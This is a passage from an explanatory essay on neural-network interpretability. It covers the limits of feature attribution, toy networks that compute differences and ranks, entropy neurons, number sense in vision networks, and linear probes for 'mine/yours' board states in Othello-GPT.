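Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that choosing a better baseline is not enough to fix this for a large class of methods. The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

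The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input changes within some range of its present value. For example, would a higher income raise this applicant's chance of a loan, or lower it? Take any two candidate answers, and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution alone. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity here is the worst-case probability that the rule keeps the first answer, taken over all models for which that answer is true. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second answer. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, so it reaches the limit.

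The reason is easiest to see with one input, where completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Changing the model's values far from x changes that average, so the score can take any value while the model's behaviour near x stays the same. A model that rises near x can therefore be given the same score as one that falls near x. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because such a model may depend on only one of them. The argument doesn't require inputs to interact, so this problem is separate from the one in the product example.

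The theorem assumes that the baseline includes input values outside the range of interest, as an all-black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions that behave as required near x and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this second assumption, but linear models do not, and the common methods work for them.

This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce models that have the problem. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) similarly treats it as showing what happens when the assumptions are too general. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that the problem is also common in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that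 input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* overstates the theorem by citing it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy intuitive requirements across broad classes of models. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly detects sensitivity to an input if the change in that input is small enough.

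Other impossibility results concern inputs that vary together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that the same method can rank such inputs differently in equivalent models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a negative result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups instead of single inputs. A joint score of 1 for the pair would fairly describe the product. But someone still has to find the right group, and the number of possible groups doubles with each added input.

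### Planting a feature and looking for it

Attributions are hard to check on natural datasets because nobody knows which features the network uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by adding a feature that the network had to use. They assigned labels to photographs of birds at random, so the birds did not predict the label. Then they altered only the images with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network that predicts these labels almost perfectly must be relying on the alteration.

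Of 100 trained networks, 70 reached over 95% accuracy on test images. In those networks, nearly 100% of the attribution should have fallen in the altered area, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the altered area covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, although a network can use either as evidence.

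In a similar test on beer reviews, the words "a" and "the" were the only clue to the label. The network was over 97% accurate, but its attention weights, which people sometimes read as attributions, put 8.6% of their total on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Models that first select some words and then classify using only those were far better at identifying the articles, and most did so almost perfectly.

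Later tests are more controlled. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses entirely synthetic settings, which are less realistic but make the correct attribution certain. For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that inserts known shortcut words, confirms that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the attribution method ranks them near the top.

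In *Feature salience*, the most troubling follow-up, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions respond at all to what a network learned. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared during training. The networks trained under the first condition used the clue, since their AUROC (the probability of ranking a random dog above a random cat) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative.

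Five attribution methods nevertheless gave similar results in all three conditions. When a test image had a watermark, they gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. The attribution maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly follow whatever stands out in the image.

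Their result is strong evidence against using these maps to discover learned shortcuts, at least in image networks like theirs. It is weaker evidence that the maps are wrong about the watermark's effect. The AUROC of networks trained without watermarks also fell, from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced images, when the watermark appeared. The watermark apparently changed their outputs, so some attribution to it may have been correct.

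### Narrower uses

One could use that distinction to defend attribution methods, since each measures something narrower than importance. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a gradient describes sensitivity to a tiny change, and SHAP is a way of sharing value among players in a game. Treating either as a measure of importance needs justification. In the product example, a Shapley value of ½ is a correct fair share for x₁, and it misleads only if someone takes it to mean that x₁ adds ½ on its own.

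The defence seems right, but accepting it means giving up much of what people want from these methods, such as finding out whether a network relies on a watermark. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours judging explanations by how well they support prediction and control. There is little such evidence for attributions. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, tests with experts on real tasks are rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions.

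Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the network on enough altered inputs to answer it. They calculate that testing whether any of ten watermark pixels matters would take about 20,000 runs to detect a real effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms. This assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, a 5% change in the pixels, and an effect of more than 1% on the output. Four runs are enough for the two-input product. But in the worst case the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that have to change together, which makes this approach impractical for whole images or long prompts.

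## Networks that compute differences and ranks

The inputs in the last section didn't show up in the correlations because they interacted, but correlations can also miss inputs that don't interact. When a network subtracts one number from another, the result may barely correlate with either.

### Subtracting one input from another

Suppose a network receives the temperature now, x₁, and the temperature an hour ago, x₂, and outputs the change, x₁ − x₂. Scale both so that they have variance 1, and call their correlation r. Then

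Cov(x₁, x₁ − x₂) = Var(x₁) − Cov(x₁, x₂) = 1 − r

Var(x₁ − x₂) = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(x₁, x₁ − x₂) = (1 − r) / √(2(1 − r)) = √((1 − r)/2)

The correlation for x₂ has the same size and the opposite sign. The table compares the difference with the sum x₁ + x₂, for which the formula is √((1 + r)/2).

| r | Correlation of x₁ with x₁ − x₂ | Correlation of x₁ with x₁ + x₂ |
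|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Temperatures an hour apart could correlate at 0.98. A high reading is then little help in predicting whether the temperature is rising, and the network appears to depend very little on either input. But if x₁ rises by 1 while x₂ stays the same, the output also rises by 1, five times its standard deviation of 0.2. The network depends on x₁ as much as it would for any other r, but the two inputs rarely differ by much in the data.

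If the same network also has a unit that adds the two temperatures, that unit correlates with each at 0.99. A researcher who ranks units by their correlation with temperature will find the adding unit first and may never look at the one that produces the output.

Linear regression on both inputs avoids the problem, since it recovers the weights 1 and −1 for any r below 1. But the researcher has to know which two inputs to include, which is easy with two thermometers and much harder when a network compares a word with some other word in a long prompt. The correlation can also be low when a network compares one input with the average of many. If every pair of n inputs correlates at r, the correlation between x₁ and its difference from their average is √((n − 1)(1 − r)/n), which is 0.14 for 100 inputs and r = 0.98.

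### A hand-built network for two numbers

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, as test cases for interpretability. One family of these networks reads a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. For a list of two, that is the position of the smaller number.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and update the same units at each step. While analysing the trained network for two numbers, ARC also built one by hand that is always right. It has two units, p and q, which start at 0. For each number x, they change to

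p ← max(0, q − p + x)

q ← max(0, p − q − x)

where the right-hand sides use the old values. After the last number, the logit for position 0 (the first number) is p − q, and the logit for position 1 is q − p. The largest logit gives the answer.

| Input | p, q after the first number | p, q after the second number | Logit for position 0 | Logit for position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | −2 | 2 |
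| (1, 3) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | −2 |
| (103, 101) | 103, 0 | 0, 2 | −2 | 2 |

After the first number, x₀, the units hold max(0, x₀) and max(0, −x₀), so p − q equals x₀. Substituting this into the second step gives the final state

p = max(0, x₁ − x₀)

q = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

The final state contains no information about the numbers except their difference, so it is the same for (3, 1) and (103, 101). If the inputs are independent, a probe could still predict x₀ from this state better than chance, because a large x₀ usually exceeds x₁. The probe would be relying on this correlation in the data, since the network has discarded x₀ itself.

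A single unit's correlation with an input also changes from step to step, even though the weights stay the same. For independent Gaussian inputs with mean 0, p correlates with x₀ at 0.86 after the first number and at −0.61 after the second. If the two inputs correlate at 0.98, p's correlation with x₀ after the second number is −0.09.

ARC trained a network with 10 weights on this task. Once its units are rescaled, its weights have the same signs as the hand-built network's. The difference between its logits is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and vary across six regions of the input space. They are almost equal in two of these regions, as in a true subtraction, but not in the other four, where the logits therefore depend on how large the numbers are as well as on their difference. The network still gets only about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

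### The second largest of three numbers

With three numbers, the correlation between an input and the correct answer can be exactly 0. For example, let the correct answer S be 1 if x₁ is the second largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between x₁ and S is 0 if the numbers are drawn independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero and has a finite variance, such as a Gaussian with mean 0.

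Flipping the sign of all three numbers reverses their order, so the largest becomes the smallest, but the middle one stays in the middle and S does not change. By symmetry, the flipped list is as likely as the original. The average of x₁S therefore equals the average of −x₁S, so both are 0. Since x₁ also has mean 0, its covariance with S is 0. The same argument works for x₂ and x₃, so no input correlates with whether x₁ is second largest, or with whether any other input is.

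The proof also works without independence, because it requires only that flipping all the signs together leaves the distribution unchanged. Correlated Gaussians with mean 0, for example, have this property.

The inputs still predict the answer nonlinearly. For independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, x₁ is second largest with probability 0.5 when it is 0, and with probability 0.04 when it is 2. Among the lists in which x₁ is second largest, its variance is 0.45, so the covariance analysis that neuroscientists use on complex cells would detect this dependence. But a network that picked the number closest to zero would also show a reduced variance. That rule is right half the time, because the number closest to zero is in the middle whenever the other two have opposite signs. If we add 10 to every number, the rule almost always picks the smallest, while the position of the second largest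 does not change.

The result is also specific to three numbers. With two Gaussian inputs, x₁ correlates at −0.56 with being second largest, because the second largest is then the smallest. With ten inputs, the correlation is 0.33. A large x₁ can therefore look like evidence against x₁ being second largest, irrelevant, or evidence for it, depending on the length of the list.

### Running maxima in a network for ten numbers

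ARC's network for ten numbers has 16 units and 432 weights, and it gives the right position 95.3% of the time. It is much harder to understand than the network for two, but ARC worked out what five of its units approximately do. With rounded weights, and x for the latest number, they follow these rules:

u₂ ← max(0, u₂ + u₄)

u₄ ← max(0, x − u₂ − u₄)

u₆ ← max(0, u₂ − x)

u₇ ← max(0, u₂ + u₄ − x)

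u₁ ← max(0, u₂ + u₄ + u₆ − u₇ − x)

Here are their activations as the network reads 2, 5, 3 and 4.

| Number read | u₂ | u₄ | u₆ | u₇ | u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit 2 holds the maximum of all the numbers before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Their sum is the running maximum, which never falls below zero because the units start at zero. Unit 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the running maximum.

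Units 6 and 1 make the same comparison as unit 7 but leave one number out of the maximum. Unit 6 leaves out the number just before the latest, and unit 1 leaves out the one before that. After the network reads the 4, unit 7 is 1, so the 4 is not the largest number. But unit 1, which leaves out the 5, is 0, so only the 5 is larger and the 4 is the second largest.

Correlations with single inputs would reveal little of this. Suppose that unit 2 holds exactly the maximum of the first nine numbers, and that the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope of a maximum is 1 for the largest number and 0 for the others, so the average slope for each of the nine is 1/9. By Stein's lemma, each number's covariance with the unit is also 1/9, which gives a correlation of 0.19. A linear regression on all nine numbers would explain only 31% of the unit's variance, even though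 they determine its value completely. Unit 7 correlates with the last number at −0.84 and with each of the others at 0.09, so it would look like a detector for low values of the last number.

ARC extended the idea into a hand-built network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy, but it has 22 units and the trained network has only 16. Most of the other 11 trained units have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to hand-built ones. ARC considers the explanation incomplete, partly because it has not used it to produce a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

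Readers of the post have since tried to explain the remaining units. One commenter approximated the total signal that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 each receive from the other units as a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how many steps ago the largest number arrived. This fits ARC's formulas, because a leave-one-out maximum equals the second-largest number if the omitted number is the largest, and the largest otherwise. The approximation explained about 99% of the variance overall, but closer to 95% for some subsets.

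Martin Keane, another commenter, found that disabling almost any unit badly reduced the network's accuracy. When he set all but the two largest inputs to zero, accuracy rose to 100%. The network's errors therefore seem to depend on the eight smaller numbers, which are irrelevant to the correct answer. He sorted most of the units into comparators, "wave" units whose activity oscillates over time, and "bridge" units, and treated units 2, 4 and 9 as special cases.

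Keane also found that the network handles the two possible orders of the largest and second-largest numbers differently. If the largest comes first, each gap between the two numbers produces a different pattern of zeros in the comparators. If the largest comes later, it sets all the comparators to zero.

The final activations mostly encode where the two largest numbers are, and only a smaller part encodes which of them is larger. Keane compared lists that have the largest number at position m and the second largest at position s with lists that have the two swapped. The correct answer changes from s to m, but the activations differ only by an offset of the form f(m) − f(s), about a quarter as large as the signal for the positions. These are informal notes on a single network, and Keane describes his account as lengthy and partly hand-waving. If his description of the offset is right, the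 small part of the activations that determines the answer is itself a difference.

### Softmax and differences between logits

Every classifier that uses softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities, makes a comparison at its output. If zᵢ is the logit for answer i, adding the same constant c to every logit gives

e^(zᵢ + c) / Σ e^(zⱼ + c) = e^c e^(zᵢ) / (e^c Σ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

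The constant cancels, so the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. In the toy spam filter, logits of 3 and 0 gave a 95% probability of spam, and logits of 13 and 10 would give the same probability.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a unit can correlate strongly with every logit without changing any probability. Suppose each logit is zᵢ = u + eᵢ, where u is the unit's activation and the eᵢ are separate contributions from the rest of the network. If u has variance 9, each eᵢ has variance 1, and all of them are independent, then u correlates with every logit at 0.95. Each eᵢ correlates with its own logit at only 0.32, although the eᵢ alone determine the probabilities.

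When a network chooses between two answers, we can avoid this by correlating inputs with the difference between the two logits. In the toy filter, exclamation marks correlate at 0.11 with one logit and at −0.94 with the other, but at 0.49 with the spam logit minus the not-spam logit. Links correlate with that difference at 0.85.

### Units that act through normalisation

Some units in language models change the output probabilities while adding almost nothing to any logit. The last steps of a transformer explain how. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running total stored as a list of numbers, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. After the last layer, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the list's mean from each entry and divides by the list's standard deviation. The unembedding matrix then turns the result into 50,257 logits,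 one for each possible next token (a word or word fragment).

The division makes every contribution relative to the size of the whole list. Suppose the list has length 3 after the mean is subtracted, and a unit adds 4 in a perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras, the new length is 5, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else to three-fifths of its former size. If the unembedding maps the added direction to zero, logits of 3 and 0 become 1.8 and 0. The probability of the first answer falls from 95% to 86%, but the ranking stays the same.

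*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that language models contain such units, which earlier researchers had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. The team searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons that have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron whose weights stay large even though it favours no token probably has some other function.

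They found that these neurons write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. This is surprising because a model with only 768 directions for producing 50,257 logits would seem to need them all.

To test whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss (its prediction error) changed. They then repeated the replacement while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect was a small fraction of the total. They also found entropy neurons in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of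 Meta's LLaMA 2.

These neurons would be hard to find by correlation. An entropy neuron multiplies the logits by a factor, so its effect on a logit depends on that logit's value. It lowers positive logits and raises negative ones. If a logit is positive about as often as it is negative, the average slope is close to zero, as it was for the product of two inputs. The effect on loss can also cancel, because lower confidence helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this cancellation by averaging the absolute size of each change.

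Removing LayerNorm is another test of the explanation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced its changing divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one place at a time, and retrained the models briefly after each replacement. The models' loss rose only slightly. Disabling each of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

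This is good evidence that the entropy neurons need LayerNorm to work. The same amount of retraining with LayerNorm left in place also weakened them, so the retraining probably accounts for part of the change. The models without LayerNorm were overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons doesn't fully explain the overconfidence.

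They also checked direct logit attribution, a common method for estimating how much a component contributes to a logit. It treats LayerNorm's divisor as fixed, so it cannot detect what entropy neurons do. For the attention components of GPT-2 Small, its average error was about half the average size of the true direct effect. In the model without LayerNorm, the error was zero.

### Number and proportion in vision networks

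A proportion is also a relative quantity, since the share of dots that are white depends on the total number of dots as well as the number of white ones. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee et al., 2026) studied how vision networks represent the number of dots in an image and the proportion that are white. None of the networks had learned to count. The study mainly compared AlexNet, an image classifier trained on photographs, with copies of it that had random weights.

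Tests of single units showed little difference between untrained and trained networks. In the untrained copies, 7.7% of the units in a late layer responded selectively to number, compared with 5.7% after training, although training made their responses sharper. A linear probe on number-selective units correctly identified which of two images had more dots 84.5% of the time before training and 85.4% after.

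The difference appeared when Cho and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of two images had the higher proportion of white dots. In most pairs, that image also had more white dots, so counting them would give the right answer. In conflict pairs it had fewer, as when one image had 4 white dots out of 6 and the other had 5 out of 10.

| AlexNet | Pairs where count and proportion agree | Conflict pairs |
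|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.9% | 49.9% |
| Trained on photographs | 78.9% | 60.6% |

Because 80% of the test pairs were agreeing pairs, overall accuracy rose only from 71.5% to 75.2%. The team repeated the test on 11 other architectures, and training improved accuracy on conflict pairs in all of them, by 2.5 to 55 percentage points.

To explain the improvement, Cho and colleagues looked at activations across many units at once. They found the directions along which the average activation changes most with number, and those along which it changes most with proportion. In all 12 architectures, training increased the angle between the two sets of directions. It also reduced the overlap between the activations for different combinations of number and proportion.

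They then edited the activations of the trained networks to change one property at a time. More overlap made the probes less accurate. Changing the angle by up to 15 degrees had little effect on accuracy, but at smaller angles, removing the directions for one quantity did more damage to the probe for the other. So two networks can allow equally accurate probes for number and proportion while keeping the two quantities separate to different degrees.

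Although these edits are interventions, they changed only the activations that the probes received. They show what a linear probe needs to decode proportion, but not whether the networks use proportion to classify photographs. The evidence also comes from only one trained copy of each architecture.

An AlexNet trained on images of random noise doesn't fit the pattern. It scored 72.5% on conflict pairs, well above the network trained on photographs, but only 52.3% on agreeing pairs. Its probe for number had a larger average error than always guessing the middle value, and its probe for proportion did only slightly better than always guessing the middle. Cho and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

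One possible cause is that the probe tends to choose the image with fewer dots in total. If an image has fewer white dots but a higher proportion of them, it must have fewer dots overall, so this rule would be right on every conflict pair. A related test supports this explanation. The noise-trained network scored 60.7% when the image with the higher proportion had fewer dots in total, and 44.0% when it had more. The network trained on photographs scored 61.2% and 67.5% in the same two cases. A probe that used only the total could not score above chance in both, so these results are better evidence that proportion is decodable from the photograph-trained network than its score on conflict pairs alone.

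## A board stored as "mine" and "yours": the Othello network

Relative quantities can also mislead researchers who use probes. A well-studied case is a network that predicts legal moves in Othello, a game in which black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares hold discs, but finding their colours requires working through every flip.

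### The first probes

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, and the data contained no description of the board or the rules. The trained network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because another copy, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

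To find out whether the network tracks the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations for each answer, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer. On a network with random weights, their best error rate was 26.7%. Non-linear probes, which have a layer of ReLU units in the middle, were wrong 11.3% of the time after the first layer and 1.7% after the seventh. On the random network, their error rate stayed above 25%.

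The linear probes' 20% error rate is worse than it sounds, because empty squares are easy to identify. Discs cover about 53% of the squares on average, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong about 26.5% of the time. If the linear probes made all their errors on discs, they got about 38% of the colours wrong, compared with 50% for guessing.

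Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the information the non-linear probes decode. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until a probe's output changed for one square, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from 2.23 without the edit to 0.22 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 1.76 to 0.18. Edits based on the linear probes produced more errors than no edit.

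The evidence seemed consistent. The network had a representation of the board and used it, and Li and colleagues concluded that this representation was inherently non-linear.

### Changing the labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he reached a different conclusion. He was sceptical of editing by gradient descent because a method that powerful can easily push a network far from its normal operation. While examining single neurons, he noticed some that fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to fire on black's moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's moves when D1 was black and E2 was white.

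These apparently opposite rules are the same rule from the viewpoint of the player about to move: D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. Nanda trained one linear probe on black's moves and another on white's. Both were nearly perfect, and the direction separating black from white in one was almost the negative of that direction in the other.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained a single linear probe on Li and colleagues' network, using all moves and the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table gives error rates in per cent, with layers numbered as in the paper.

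| Probe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 25.2 | 25.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 25.2 | 25.6 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 11.4 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 5.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the new labels, the linear probe was more accurate than the non-linear probe had been with the old ones.

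Probing for "mine" and "yours" also made interventions much simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. Over 1,000 test cases, this cut the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10, close to the gradient method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc.

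They also trained a probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the probe's direction for one flipped disc reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. The effect was clear, but less complete than for "mine" and "yours".

### Why the first linear probe failed

Consider a square with a disc on it. Let c be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The network stores m = ct, which is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Since c² = 1, the product mc equals t, so

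Cov(m, c) = E[mc] − E[m]E[c] = E[t] − E[m]E[c]

Black and white move about equally often, so E[t] is close to 0. The other term is small unless the disc on the square is much more often one colour than the other and also belongs much more often to one side (the player about to move or the opponent). Suppose the disc is black 55% of the time and belongs to the player about to move 40% of the time. Then E[c] = 0.1 and E[m] = −0.2, and the correlation between m and c is only 0.02.

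The correlation between m and c is 1 on black's moves, where t = 1 and so m = c, and −1 on white's moves, where m = −c. A linear probe trained on all moves has to use one direction for both cases, so the two correlations cancel.

Even with access to t, a weighted sum cannot reproduce the colour, because the colour is a product, c = mt, like x₁x₂ earlier. A non-linear probe with two ReLU units can reproduce it. Nanda conjectured that the non-linear probes had learned to compute this product. If so, the network stored ownership in a simple form and the probes converted it to colour.

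Edits with the linear colour probes failed for the same reason. To make a disc black, one has to push the activations towards "mine" on black's moves and towards "yours" on white's, so no single direction represents "black".

The failed probe showed that colour could not be linearly decoded with much accuracy. The researchers had tested only one way of describing the board, so the network could still have represented it linearly using a different variable.

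### Finding the variable without guessing it

In hindsight, the rules of Othello point to the right variable. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Let c now stand for the whole board, with 0 for empty squares, and let L(c, t) be the set of legal moves. Then

L(c, t) = L(−c, −t)

The legal moves are L(c, 1) when t = 1 and L(c, −1) = L(−c, 1) when t = −1. Both equal L(ct, 1), so the legal moves depend on the colours only through m = ct. A network that stores m can use the same weights to find legal moves for both players. Other symmetries suggest variables in the same way, although a trained network may not exploit these symmetries.

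A researcher who hasn't noticed the symmetry can split the data, for instance into odd and even moves, train a separate probe on each group, and compare the probes' directions. If both probes are accurate but point in opposite directions, the network probably stores the label multiplied by whatever distinguishes the two groups. The researcher still has to guess how to split the data, but "odd or even move" is easier to guess than "mine or yours".

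A large gap between linear and non-linear probes is another clue. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the non-linear probe was doing further computation on a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had expected a truly non-linear representation. Another clue was that some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, a pattern that can be seen without any labels for the board.

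Automatic methods have had mixed success. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites a 2024 report in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello network, but it also cites studies that recovered board states with SAEs. Even when an SAE finds a useful direction, someone has to work out what it means.

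Cao and colleagues looked for rule violations instead of board squares. They measured how far the activations moved between one move and the next, compared this with the usual distance at that point in 2,000 legal games, and looked for a change around each move. Their score ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% with the best of eight types of SAE. The method needs legal games for comparison, and a high score doesn't identify which variable the network stores. The score could point a researcher to places worth examining, but the scores of legal and illegal moves overlapped considerably.

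### Whether the labels created the result

One could object that the researchers kept changing the labels until a linear probe worked. With enough possible labels, some probe will succeed, and its success may be due more to the experimenter's choice of labels than to the network.

Neither m ("mine" or "yours") nor c (black or white) is simpler in itself, because each is the other multiplied by t (whose turn it is). If the network had stored colour and turn, the "mine/yours" probe would have failed and the "black/white" probe would have succeeded. The difference between the two probes' results must therefore come from the activations.

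"Mine" and "yours" may still be easier to predict from the list of moves. Garg (2026) tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* by training classifiers on simple facts about the moves, such as who placed a disc on a square and how long ago. These classifiers did not compute any flips.

| Labels | Best classifier without flips | Linear classifier without flips | Linear probe on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
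| Black/white/empty | 80% | 76% | 74% |
| Mine/yours/empty | 81% | 80% | 99% |

The new labels made the task slightly easier for the linear classifier, but not nearly enough to explain the probe's improvement. The linear colour probe did worse than a classifier that ignored flips, so its 74% accuracy is not evidence that the network computes flips. The "mine/yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between the best classifier and perfect accuracy. Garg notes that this share depends on the classifier used for comparison, because one that roughly approximated the flips would leave a smaller gap. However, Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original studies did, so the probes' measured accuracy is probably an underestimate.

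Together with the interventions, this seems to answer the main objection, but a weaker form of it remains because some descriptions are interchangeable. "Belongs to the player who just moved" is −m (ignoring the rare turns when a player has no legal move), and we couldn't use a linear probe to determine which description is better. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, depending on which quantity we consider natural.

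The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the board still worked then, reducing the errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

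### Other architectures and training data

Later studies have mostly kept the relative labels. For example, *How GPT learns layer by layer*, a 2025 study of an eight-layer model, trains linear probes for empty, own and enemy squares at every layer. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier work found a linear representation of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and clearer representations in deeper networks.

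Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They criticise probing and instead align the internal representations of different models with one another. This needs no board labels, so it avoids the worry about the experimenter's choice of labels. In their view, the results are more direct evidence that language models can learn the Othello board. But a match between two models would show only that they share some structure, and identifying that structure as a board of "mine" and "yours" would take further work.

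The training data seems to matter more than the architecture. Li and colleagues also trained a network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and tested it on the rest. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and even the best non-linear probe had an error rate of 9.4%. Cao and colleagues describe a later test by Vafa and colleagues, in which a championship-trained network accepted a move after one sequence but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal moves, most of the resulting games were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Random play reaches many more kinds of position, which may make tracking the board more useful than learning common sequences.

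### Several games in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line. In another, DelFlank, a move removes the trapped discs. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked for every game. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could also edit the network's internal board in a variant nearly as well as a probe trained on that variant.

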